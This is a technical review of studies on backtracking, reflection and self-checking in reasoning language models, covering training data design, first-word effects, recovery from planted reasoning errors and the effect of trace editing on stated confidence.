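Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model practises on its own failed walks. A reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for each step are enough to teach it to retreat steadily. The expected length then grows only in proportion to $WK$. With three branches, three stages and five paths per stage, $WK$ is 9 and $WL^K$ is 375. Wei and Kim also proved that a second model can learn to retreat by copying the first model's walks, since those walks include dead ends.

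Real language models may behave less badly than this. The model in the proof stores separate probabilities for each position and direction, so what it learns about going forward can't carry over to going back, whereas a language model uses the same weights for both. The proof also assumes that the starting model sometimes turns back by chance, which gives reinforcement learning something to strengthen. Llama may have improved so little on Countdown because it seldom turned back at the start.

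### How much backtracking to include

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more backtracking in the training data brings further gains, using programs that solve puzzles and record their steps. For Countdown and Sudoku, the program searched a tree of possible moves. The researchers took the path to the solution and inserted a chosen number of wrong moves, each followed by an explicit return to the last good step. In one Countdown example with a target of 124, the trace reaches 200, subtracts 47 to get 153, then goes back to 200 and subtracts 76 instead.

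They fine-tuned models on these traces as a warm-up, then applied reinforcement learning. The third puzzle, Arc-1D, asks for the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Backtracks per warm-up example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 23.4% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
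| 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (Sudoku: 10) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

The Countdown column includes a comparison with linear solutions, which Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiment lacked. Warm-up on perfect solutions without backtracking led to a lower score than no warm-up, while a single backtrack per example raised the score by more than 20 points. With three backtracks, that advantage disappeared. One backtrack was also best for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and the newer Qwen3.5-2B, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

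On Arc-1D, almost all of the gain came from exposure to the program's solutions, and adding backtracks slightly reduced it. The Sudoku results are too erratic to firmly establish Cai and colleagues' conclusion that harder puzzles need more backtracking. The 3B model scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.8% and 28.0% with the same warm-ups, so the zeros look more like failed training runs than effects of the number of backtracks. Five backtracks were best for the 7B model (32.1%), while ten were slightly better than five for Llama (26.9% against 25.2%).

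The number of backtracks per solution also changes after the warm-up. A Countdown solution with one backtrack takes roughly a hundred tokens to write, but the finished model that was warmed up on such solutions averaged 796 output tokens, compared with 109 for the model given none. Reinforcement learning probably increased the number of backtracks, in which case the warm-up mainly helped by introducing the model to backtracking.

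Models trained to copy a search program also copy its faults. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Countdown traces from a program that solved only 57% of its puzzles. The models made mistakes on much the same puzzles as the program, and larger models did no better. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, a model trained on these traces solved nearly 70% of new ones and had moved away from the program's order of search. Flawed demonstrations of backtracking can therefore still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

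Both studies use puzzles where a program can generate every wrong turn. As a first test on ordinary mathematics, Cai and colleagues had a stronger model insert one mistake and its correction into the worked solutions of the MATH dataset. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct then scored 25.7%, compared with 20.8% after a warm-up on the original solutions. However, the stronger model also rewrote the solutions, so some of the gain may come from better explanations.

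### How reflection can improve the first answer

In all these experiments, the added backtracking came before the answer. Kang and colleagues had found that reflection after a correct answer mostly confirms what the model has already concluded, and they tested whether it is useful in training. They collected mathematics traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They made six datasets by cutting each trace at its first candidate answer, then at its second, and so on up to the sixth. The first dataset contains no reflection, and the amount increases with each later cut.

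After each cut, the model that had written the trace ended its thinking and wrote a final solution. This matters because traces that break off abruptly can be poor training examples. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a web-browsing agent completed 41.5% of its test tasks after training on a teacher model's full reasoning, 33.6% after training with the reasoning removed, and 26.8% to 31.0% after training with the reasoning cut off partway.

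Traces with more reflection are longer, so Kang and colleagues limited every dataset to 28 million tokens, which left 6,754 problems in the first-cut dataset and 3,405 in the sixth-cut dataset. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset. Averaged over the two models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the sixth-cut data than on the first-cut data. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain. Later correction accounted for only 0.3 points, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace.

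This suggests that reflection can matter in training while adding little at answer time. During training, a model learns to predict every token of the trace, which adjusts the same weights it will use to write its first answer to the next problem, so a second solution by another method serves as another worked example. At answer time, a second solution comes too late to improve the first and can only lead the model to keep or change it. If a user stopped both kinds of model at their first candidate answer, before either had reflected on the problem, the sixth-cut models would still be ahead by 3.75 points.

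Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection helps by showing several approaches to the same problem. They did not test this. One test would be to compare reflections that use a new method with reflections that repeat the old one. The extra reflection might also help by improving the models' checking before their first answer. The number of tokens before that answer stayed about the same, so the models probably weren't checking more, but each check could have been more effective.

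Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than it increased the contribution of reflection. Compared with their versions before reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 points in a 7B reasoning model and 4.6 points in a 32B one, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Which reasoning habits are worth copying

More reflection in the training data is not always better, because models seem to learn bad habits from some kinds of exploration. Li and colleagues trained models on R1's and gpt-oss-120b's traces for the same half a million problems, using only traces that reached the correct answer. Every model did better on average when trained on gpt-oss's traces than on R1's, by about 5 points for three Qwen models and 21 points for Llama3.1-8B.

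The main difference between the two sets is that R1 branches more often. In its traces, 33.3% of steps proposed an alternative and 62.0% carried a line of reasoning forward, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. More than half the time, R1 followed one proposal with another without working out the first. Checks and backtracks together made up less than 5% of steps in both sets, so we can learn about exploring alternatives from this comparison, but very little about the other two behaviours.

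To test whether this branching was responsible, Li and colleagues removed some of R1's traces and trained again. They ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 96,000 tokens per answer for Qwen2.5-7B and 32,000 for Qwen3-8B.

| R1 traces used for training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
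|---|---|---|
| All | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Without the 20% that branch most | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Without the 20% that branch least | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| Without the longest 20% | 48.4% | 54.5% |

Removing the traces that branch most helped, and the last row shows that this was not simply because the remaining traces were shorter. But removing a trace also removes its problem. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, which may be why removing them did so much harm, and the traces that branch most may come from problems that teach little. A stricter test would keep every problem and replace traces that branch a lot with traces for the same problems that branch less.

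Another experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping every trace and deleting a random 10% of the steps in each. Accuracy fell more for models trained on the shortened gpt-oss traces than for those trained on R1's, which lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. This fits the idea that many of R1's steps don't help it reach an answer. It is also compatible with Kang and colleagues' result, because the reflections they studied came after a complete solution and usually reached an answer again, whereas R1's extra proposals were often ideas that it dropped immediately.

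A model can also lose these behaviours through training on the output of a teacher that rarely shows them. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, it used backtracking phrases such as "wait" in every trace. Only 11% of the teacher's traces contained any, perhaps because the teacher was given the correct product and told to be concise. After training on those traces, the model backtracked in 13% of its own. Its accuracy still rose from 1.2% to 31.0%, so the gain from learning the teacher's chemistry far outweighed any loss from backtracking less.

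Further training on its own correct answers brought the model to 42.8% accuracy, and it backtracked in only 15% of traces. Prompting it to consider alternatives more than doubled the rate of backtracking phrases but did not improve accuracy. When Aneesh and colleagues told the final model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the model abandoned enough correct answers that accuracy fell by 9.2 points. They did not train a comparison model on chemistry traces that include backtracking, so infrequent backtracking may not be the cause of this weakness.

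A model can backtrack less even when its reasoning traces get longer. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, training on worked examples reduced backtracking while the average trace grew from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens.

### Training models to check their own answers

Kang and colleagues found no sign that training a model on traces in which another model corrects mistakes makes it better at correcting them. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. From these they built five training datasets in which the share of correcting traces ranged from none to all. The trained models' accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points, with no trend. When a candidate answer was wrong, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, regardless of the share of correcting traces.

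Rewarding a model for judging its answers correctly seems to work better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer mathematics problems, then rewarded them only for correctly saying whether each answer was right, not for solving the problems. Half of the answers in each training batch were right and half wrong, so a model could not earn rewards by always approving. For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, with rewards for correct solutions. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

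| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used far fewer tokens. One reason may be that a model can judge an answer by working out the problem again, so rewarding good judgement also rewards some good solving. Training to solve may also have helped only a little, which would make it fairly easy to match. When the 1.5B model took its most common answer from many attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it scored 52.2% with neither kind of training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

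Chen and colleagues also argue that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model better at checking answers, but their results support this only for the smaller models, not the largest. On solutions written by another model, the 1.5B model's judgements were right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after training to solve problems and 62.3% after training to judge answers. The 7B model went from 64.5% to 68.8% after training to solve, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached after training to judge. The advantage of training to judge over training to solve may therefore shrink as models grow, but the study included no model larger than 7B.

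The judging skill did carry over to correcting errors during reasoning. GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the 7B model had to continue from them. It reached the right answer clearly more often after training to judge than after training to solve, and training to solve barely improved on the original model. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the three models average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which is 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to solve. For the 3B model, however, alternating was no better than training only to judge, and the additional judging requires more computation.

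## On which tasks does backtracking help, and on which does it hurt?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and number puzzles, where a model can usually check its work. On a simple question of fact, it has only its own memory to check against, and backtracking can make it abandon a correct answer. How much backtracking helps also depends on how hard a mistake is to undo and whether the model recognises it.

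### Setting the reasoning mode with one word

Nguyen and colleagues switched distilled R1 models between linear and backtracking reasoning by fixing the first word of the trace, and measured how the switch affected accuracy. DeepSeek had trained these models on a mixture of R1's traces, which backtrack, and outputs from its ordinary model V3, which mostly don't. Nothing in the data explained why a problem received one style or the other. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the models therefore learned to choose a style from superficial cues.

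Models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters were tested on AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were longer, contained more checks and generally scored better than traces that began with words such as "To". Accuracy varied by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8, depending on the first word.

On arithmetic in unusual number bases, the models mostly reasoned without backtracking by default. Starting their reasoning with a word such as "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%. The paper doesn't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points, and it shows the scores only in a chart. From a starting accuracy of 30%, for example, a relative gain of 60% would give 48%, while a gain of 60 points would give 90%.

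In one example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default, it added the columns in a single pass. It correctly found that 6 + 5 gives a 4 and a carried 1, but then dropped the 4 and answered 116. When its trace had to begin with "Okay", the model converted both numbers to base 10 (48 + 35 = 83) and converted the sum back to get 146, then added the columns directly and got 146 again. The two methods could have given different answers, so getting the same one from both was evidence that it was right.

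Linear reasoning did better on questions about capital cities, although the models mostly wrote long traces by default. Asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B immediately named Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", the model first said that Athens is the capital, then considered Thessaloniki, switched between the two several times and finally answered Thessaloniki. Its checks couldn't resolve the question because they all relied on the same unreliable memory.

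A simple calculation shows why the two tasks differ. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability $a$, and that reconsidering corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

Reconsidering raises accuracy only if $c/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $c$ is the chance of correcting a wrong answer, and $s$ is the chance of spoiling a right one. If the model's first answers are right 90% of the time, $c$ must be more than nine times $s$. If they are right half the time, $c$ only has to exceed $s$. Converting between number bases is an independent check, which should raise $c$ and lower $s$, while a second guess from memory may do neither.

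### Easy and hard problems

Models have more wrong answers to correct on harder problems. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Opening* with a more controlled version of the first-word experiment. They took the first 50 tokens of a trace from a distilled R1 model, changed only the first word and had the model continue from there.

| Model | Benchmark | Began with "To" or "First" | Changed to "Okay" | Began with "Okay" or "Alright" | Changed to "To" |
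|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 82.8% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 92.0% | 92.9% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.2% | 88.5% | 84.9% |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 66.5% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 75.8% | 86.4% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 58.6% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 79.3% |

Changing the first word to "Okay" removed between a third and a half of the errors on MATH-500, but only 11% to 17% of the errors on the easier GSM8K. These results may understate the gains on MATH-500, because Liu and colleagues limited reasoning to 8,192 tokens and counted unfinished traces as wrong.

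The opposite change, from "Okay" or "Alright" to "To", did much less harm, perhaps because the model still reasoned at length. On MATH-500, these changed traces still had 1,400 to 2,200 tokens after the first 50. Traces that originally began with "To" or "First" had only about 340, and changing the opening to "Okay" raised this to between 1,800 and 2,800. The first thousand or so extra tokens therefore seem to matter far more than later ones.

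Like a ban on words such as "wait", this experiment changes several things at once. A trace that begins with "Okay" contains both more backtracking and more calculation, so some of the gain may come from the extra length alone.

### Backtracking or starting again

Instead of backtracking, a model can make several separate attempts and keep one that works. Qin and colleagues compared the two methods on Countdown and on hard Sudoku grids with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each game they trained two small models from scratch. The backtracking model learned from a search program's full traces, including the dead ends, while the direct model learned from only the correct path in each trace.

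To make the comparison fair, both models used the same number of arithmetic operations per puzzle. The backtracking model wrote one trace of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The direct model made as many attempts as that number of operations allowed, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

This gives the direct model more tokens to work with, because a language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. If $\alpha$ is the cost per token of everything else and $\beta$ sets the cost of these comparisons, then roughly

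$$\text{one trace of } L \text{ tokens: } \alpha L + \beta L^2 \qquad n \text{ traces of } L/n \text{ tokens: } \alpha L + \frac{\beta L^2}{n}$$

The total number of tokens is the same, but splitting them among ten attempts cuts the second part of the cost to a tenth.

On Countdown, separate attempts solved more puzzles at every level of computation. On Sudoku, backtracking won, though its lead shrank as the amount of computation grew. Qin and colleagues give three reasons for the difference:

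- The Countdown model copied the search program's inefficient order of search. The direct model was free to find its own way and solved most of the puzzles it could solve within ten attempts.
- The backtracking model wrote out steps it didn't need. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of its training traces, it did about as well as the direct model.
- Sudoku requires a much longer series of choices, so starting again wastes more work.

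The third reason is the most useful for predicting results on other tasks. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations. If the model had an even chance of choosing each operation correctly, one attempt in eight would succeed. With 20 such choices, only about one attempt in a million would succeed. A model that noticed each wrong choice immediately and undid only that one would need about 40 guesses on average.

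The first reason concerns training more than the task. The Sudoku program solved about 97% of its puzzles, far more than the Countdown program. Reinforcement learning later brought the Countdown backtracking model to about the level of the original direct model. The same training raised the direct model's single-attempt success rate to just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts added little.

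Answers in both games are also trivial to check, so one right attempt out of many can count as a success. Without an easy way to check answers, separate attempts only produce a list of candidates, and choosing the most common one may not help much, as DeepSeek found with GPT-4o on AIME.

### Dead ends that are hard to recognise

A long series of choices makes backtracking more valuable, but it can also make a wrong choice harder to notice. In *FINEREASON*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models partly completed puzzles and asked whether each could still be solved. The puzzles included Sudoku and the Game of 24, which is like Countdown with a fixed target of 24. OpenAI's o1 recognised 95.6% of the unsolvable puzzles in the Game of 24 but 73.2% of those in Sudoku. GPT-4o also recognised 95.6% in the Game of 24, but only 6.4% in Sudoku.

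GPT-4o treated nearly every Sudoku position as solvable, so it would almost never have had a reason to turn back. Even when Chen and colleagues told the models whether a position was solvable, most were much better at finding a valid next move than at undoing the last one. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the Sudoku model that Qin and colleagues trained had an advantage over general models because its training traces showed exactly when to turn back.

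### Misleading first impressions

Backtracking can also help when the most obvious answer is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters that backtracks without writing anything. It reasons by passing its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a word. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and read out its top answer after each of 30 passes. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so each readout is the answer it would have given if it had stopped there.

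Huginn is counted as backtracking when one option leads for at least three passes in a row, then another leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. For example, when asked what kind of animal a starfish is, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". It backtracked in 32% of instances, and its answers in those instances were 34% more accurate than in the others.

Cui and Ye's other figures suggest that the 34% is a relative difference rather than one in percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify which. The new answer, which is by definition the final answer, was right in 52% of backtracks. A gap of 34 points would put the accuracy of the other instances at about 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options, while a relative gap would put it at about 39%.

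Neither reading shows that backtracking caused the gain, because the questions on which Huginn backtracks may differ from the rest. Comparing its answers before and after each backtrack is more informative. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72% of backtracks, and one of the other two wrong options in the remaining 28%.

Those figures include no cases in which Huginn abandoned a right answer. If there were none, backtracking corrected a wrong answer about half the time and did no harm. But if Cui and Ye left such cases out, the benefit is smaller than it looks.

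In an experiment that varied the wrong options, Huginn's preferences took 54% more passes to settle when those options were plausible than when they had nothing to do with the question. So tempting wrong answers cause longer deliberation, at least in this one small model, but the experiment didn't measure whether the extra deliberation improves accuracy.

### Recovery from planted errors

Researchers can test whether a model detects mistakes in its own trace by inserting one and letting the model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had already solved. At one of five points in a correct trace, they inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph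 from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about another topic. Each model then continued the altered trace eight times.

The models usually reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. They recovered less well from early changes, and the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did worst. Recovery made traces longer. In QwQ-32B, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 16% and a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 167%.

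von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label sentences that expressed doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Doubt normally appeared in about 15% of sentences. It rose sharply after a planted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. However, traces that recovered contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't, so expressing doubt was no guarantee of recovery.

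Removing doubt did seem to do some harm. When another model paraphrased a partial reasoning trace, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7% and stayed low as the original model continued. The paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the planted errors did, and it made most models' traces much shorter. The researchers compared 100 paraphrased traces with the originals by hand to check that the content was the same, but the unfamiliar style might have contributed to the loss of accuracy along with the missing doubt.

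A model can also recover without any visible correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes cases in which the trace remained wrong after a planted error but the final answer was right. A classifier trained on the models' activations gave a positive signal in these cases, while its scores for failed recoveries were between 34% and 70%, fairly close to chance. Counting expressions of doubt may therefore miss some errors that models detect.

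Models rarely correct their own wrong answers after finishing a solution. The recovery rates here may be higher because von Recum and colleagues used only problems the models could solve, and because a planted error is often one that the model would not have made itself. A model's own mistake may come from a misunderstanding that also affects its checks.

The type of error matters too. In a separate test, von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in a solution. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B found 89.4% of these steps in arithmetic, where it could redo the sum, but only 30.7% in word sorting.

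Models recovered much less reliably when the error came near the beginning of a solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted a small error in the first 100 tokens, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong arithmetic operation. Either the model being tested or another model wrote this opening.

| Model | Type | GSM8K, no error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening | MATH-500, no error | Error in own opening |
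|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reasoning | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Ordinary | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Ordinary | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 45.4% | 14.4% |

R1 recovered almost completely, while the smallest model in the table usually carried the error through to its answer. QwQ did much worse after another model's opening than after its own. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often did not start checking its work unless the opening was in a suitable style. This resembles the first-word effect, in which a model is able to check its work but whether it does so depends on how the trace begins.

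The hardest test replaces the whole beginning of the trace with unhelpful reasoning, which the model must continue from. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds: empty rambling, reasoning about another question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and incorrect reasoning. Distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters could usually identify the first three as unhelpful when asked directly. But all four lowered accuracy when the models had to continue from them, and larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from a short passage about another question.

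The two studies also found different effects from prompting a model to reconsider. von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after the planted text on logic problems, and the recovery rate rose by 20.5 percentage points when that text was about another topic and came early. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" and found only a small improvement for irrelevant text. The results probably differ because models in the first study had begun solving the right problem before the interruption and had sound work to return to, while in the second study the irrelevant text was all the reasoning they had.

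## Does editing out backtracking and alternatives make stated confidence less accurate?

The experiments so far mostly measured whether models get fewer answers right without their slow-thinking behaviours. Yoon and colleagues also measured models' stated confidence. When they edited backtracking and alternatives out of one model's traces, the model answered factual questions about as accurately as before but became far more overconfident. However, the edit also deleted hedging phrases, which seems to explain about half of the increase in calibration error.

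### Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The study first compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. One comparison used a single model, Qwen3, with its thinking mode on and off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice tests.

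The prompt told each model to work out an answer, assess its own thinking so far, and then choose one of ten confidence bands. Three of the reasoning models rarely made the assessment, so the researchers let them finish reasoning and then added a sentence that started it. These are the results on the factual questions, with the ordinary model's score first:

| Models | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
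|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 0.129 → 0.063 | 0.769 → 0.807 | 0.297 → 0.226 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
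| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 | 0.403 → 0.226 | 0.572 → 0.757 |

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice questions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. The full results contain a fourth exception, on MMLU-Pro's mathematical questions, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5 (0.105 compared with 0.094).

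The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one. The researchers therefore consider these models' higher AUROC undeserved. But lowering confidence when no option matches is sensible, because the worked-out answer must then be wrong, and the reasoning models were given the same options.

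The rows for QwQ and Qwen3 also appear to contain an error. They match to three decimal places on accuracy and all three calibration measures for all six question sets, which would almost never happen with two different models. Qwen3 with thinking on scored 74.2% on TriviaQA in two further tests, not the 76.8% in the duplicated row, so that row probably belongs to QwQ. The main finding doesn't depend on this row, because thinking still improved Qwen3's score on every calibration measure for both factual sets when models expressed their confidence only in words.

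The size of the reasoning models' advantage depends on how they choose tokens and how they state their confidence. In these tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B normally chose the most probable token at each step. With its recommended setting, which picks tokens partly at random, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.767, no better than Qwen2.5's 0.769, though its ECE was still much lower. When the models wrote a percentage instead of choosing a band, the reasoning models had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, but GLM-Z1's ECE on NonambigQA was worse than GLM-4's (0.306 compared with 0.217).

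The factual questions give the fairest comparison. On SuperGPQA's mathematical questions, EXAONE-Deep got 57.1% right and its ordinary counterpart 34.3%, and a gain that large can improve ECE and the Brier score by itself. On the factual sets, accuracy never differed by more than seven points, and four of the six reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA. So better accuracy can't explain the reasoning models' better calibration on factual questions. But reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their training, so this comparison can't show that slow thinking is responsible.

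### Confidence as the trace unfolds

Yoon and colleagues tested when calibration improves by cutting traces off at every tenth of their length and making the model state an answer and a confidence at each point. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA, each further tenth lowered ECE by about 0.007 and raised AUROC by about 0.008. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning.

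In one example, researchers asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, wherever they stopped its reasoning, but its confidence rose when it identified Cleisthenes as the council's creator, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

These results fit the idea that checks and alternatives adjust the model's confidence, but longer pieces of the trace also contain more of everything else, including plain recall of facts. The statistical tests are also less convincing than they look because they treat the 11 points along each trend as independent, although every point uses the same questions and each cut trace contains all the shorter ones.

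### The trace-editing ablation

The ablation used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the two factual sets. The researchers made four altered versions of each trace:

- Without confidence reasoning: the trace stops just before the sentence that starts the model's assessment of its own thinking.
- Without epistemic markers: GPT-4.1 removes or rephrases expressions of doubt or certainty, such as "I think" and "maybe", but keeps every step of the reasoning, including any "Wait".
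- Without non-linear reasoning: GPT-4.1 rewrites the trace as a direct path to the final answer, leaving out backtracking and side exploration.
- No trace: the model answers immediately.

The model then gave a new answer and confidence based on each version. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 three examples they had written and instructed it not to correct factual errors.

One of the questions asks which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The original trace, about 250 words long, suggests Denmark, rules out Britain and Canada, considers Sweden and Norway, and settles on Denmark while stating that the model has no direct knowledge. The version without epistemic markers covers the same countries in about 180 words. The 60-word linear version states that orders are honours, that this one is associated with Denmark, and that the answer is therefore Denmark.

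In the table, TQA stands for TriviaQA and NQA for NonambigQA.

| Trace | Accuracy, TQA | Accuracy, NQA | ECE, TQA | ECE, NQA | Brier, TQA | Brier, NQA | AUROC, TQA | AUROC, NQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.491 | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.157 | 0.241 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| Without confidence reasoning | 0.722 | 0.494 | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.247 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Without epistemic markers | 0.726 | 0.500 | 0.109 | 0.262 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
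| Without non-linear reasoning | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.179 | 0.320 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.697 | 0.457 | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.365 | 0.689 | 0.618 |

With the linear trace, accuracy hardly changed, but ECE almost quadrupled on TriviaQA and rose by three quarters on NonambigQA. The Brier score and AUROC also got worse on both datasets.

To see what these ECE figures mean in practice, suppose that the model is overconfident in every band. ECE is then its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

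$$\text{average confidence} = \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE} = 0.731 + 0.161 = 0.892$$

On TriviaQA, the model's average stated confidence would be about 89% with the linear version of its trace and 77% with the original, but it would be right 73% of the time with either. Someone who relied on the linear version's confidence would expect about 108 wrong answers to 1,000 questions and get 269. On NonambigQA, the linear version would raise average confidence from 69% to 84%, while the model would get only half the questions right.

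### Which version is the fair baseline?

Comparing the linear trace with the original overstates the effect of non-linear reasoning, because the two differ in other ways. GPT-4.1 saw only the part of the trace before the model's assessment of its own thinking. Its instructions, which the paper prints in an appendix, also told it to delete expressions of uncertainty and confidence when it made a trace linear. The linear trace therefore lacks the assessment and the hedges as well as the backtracking and alternatives. (The model may have repeated the assessment after the edit, in which case the first of these differences disappears, but the paper doesn't specify.)

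The other rows of the table help to separate these changes:

| Linear trace compared with | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.119 | −0.048 | +0.146 | −0.021 |
| Without confidence reasoning | +0.098 | −0.029 | +0.154 | +0.010 |
| Without epistemic markers | +0.052 | −0.103 | +0.079 | −0.056 |

GPT-4.1 edited the trace without confidence reasoning, so that trace is the fairest baseline for the edit as a whole. Against this baseline, ECE still rises a great deal on both datasets, but AUROC falls only slightly on TriviaQA and rises slightly on NonambigQA.

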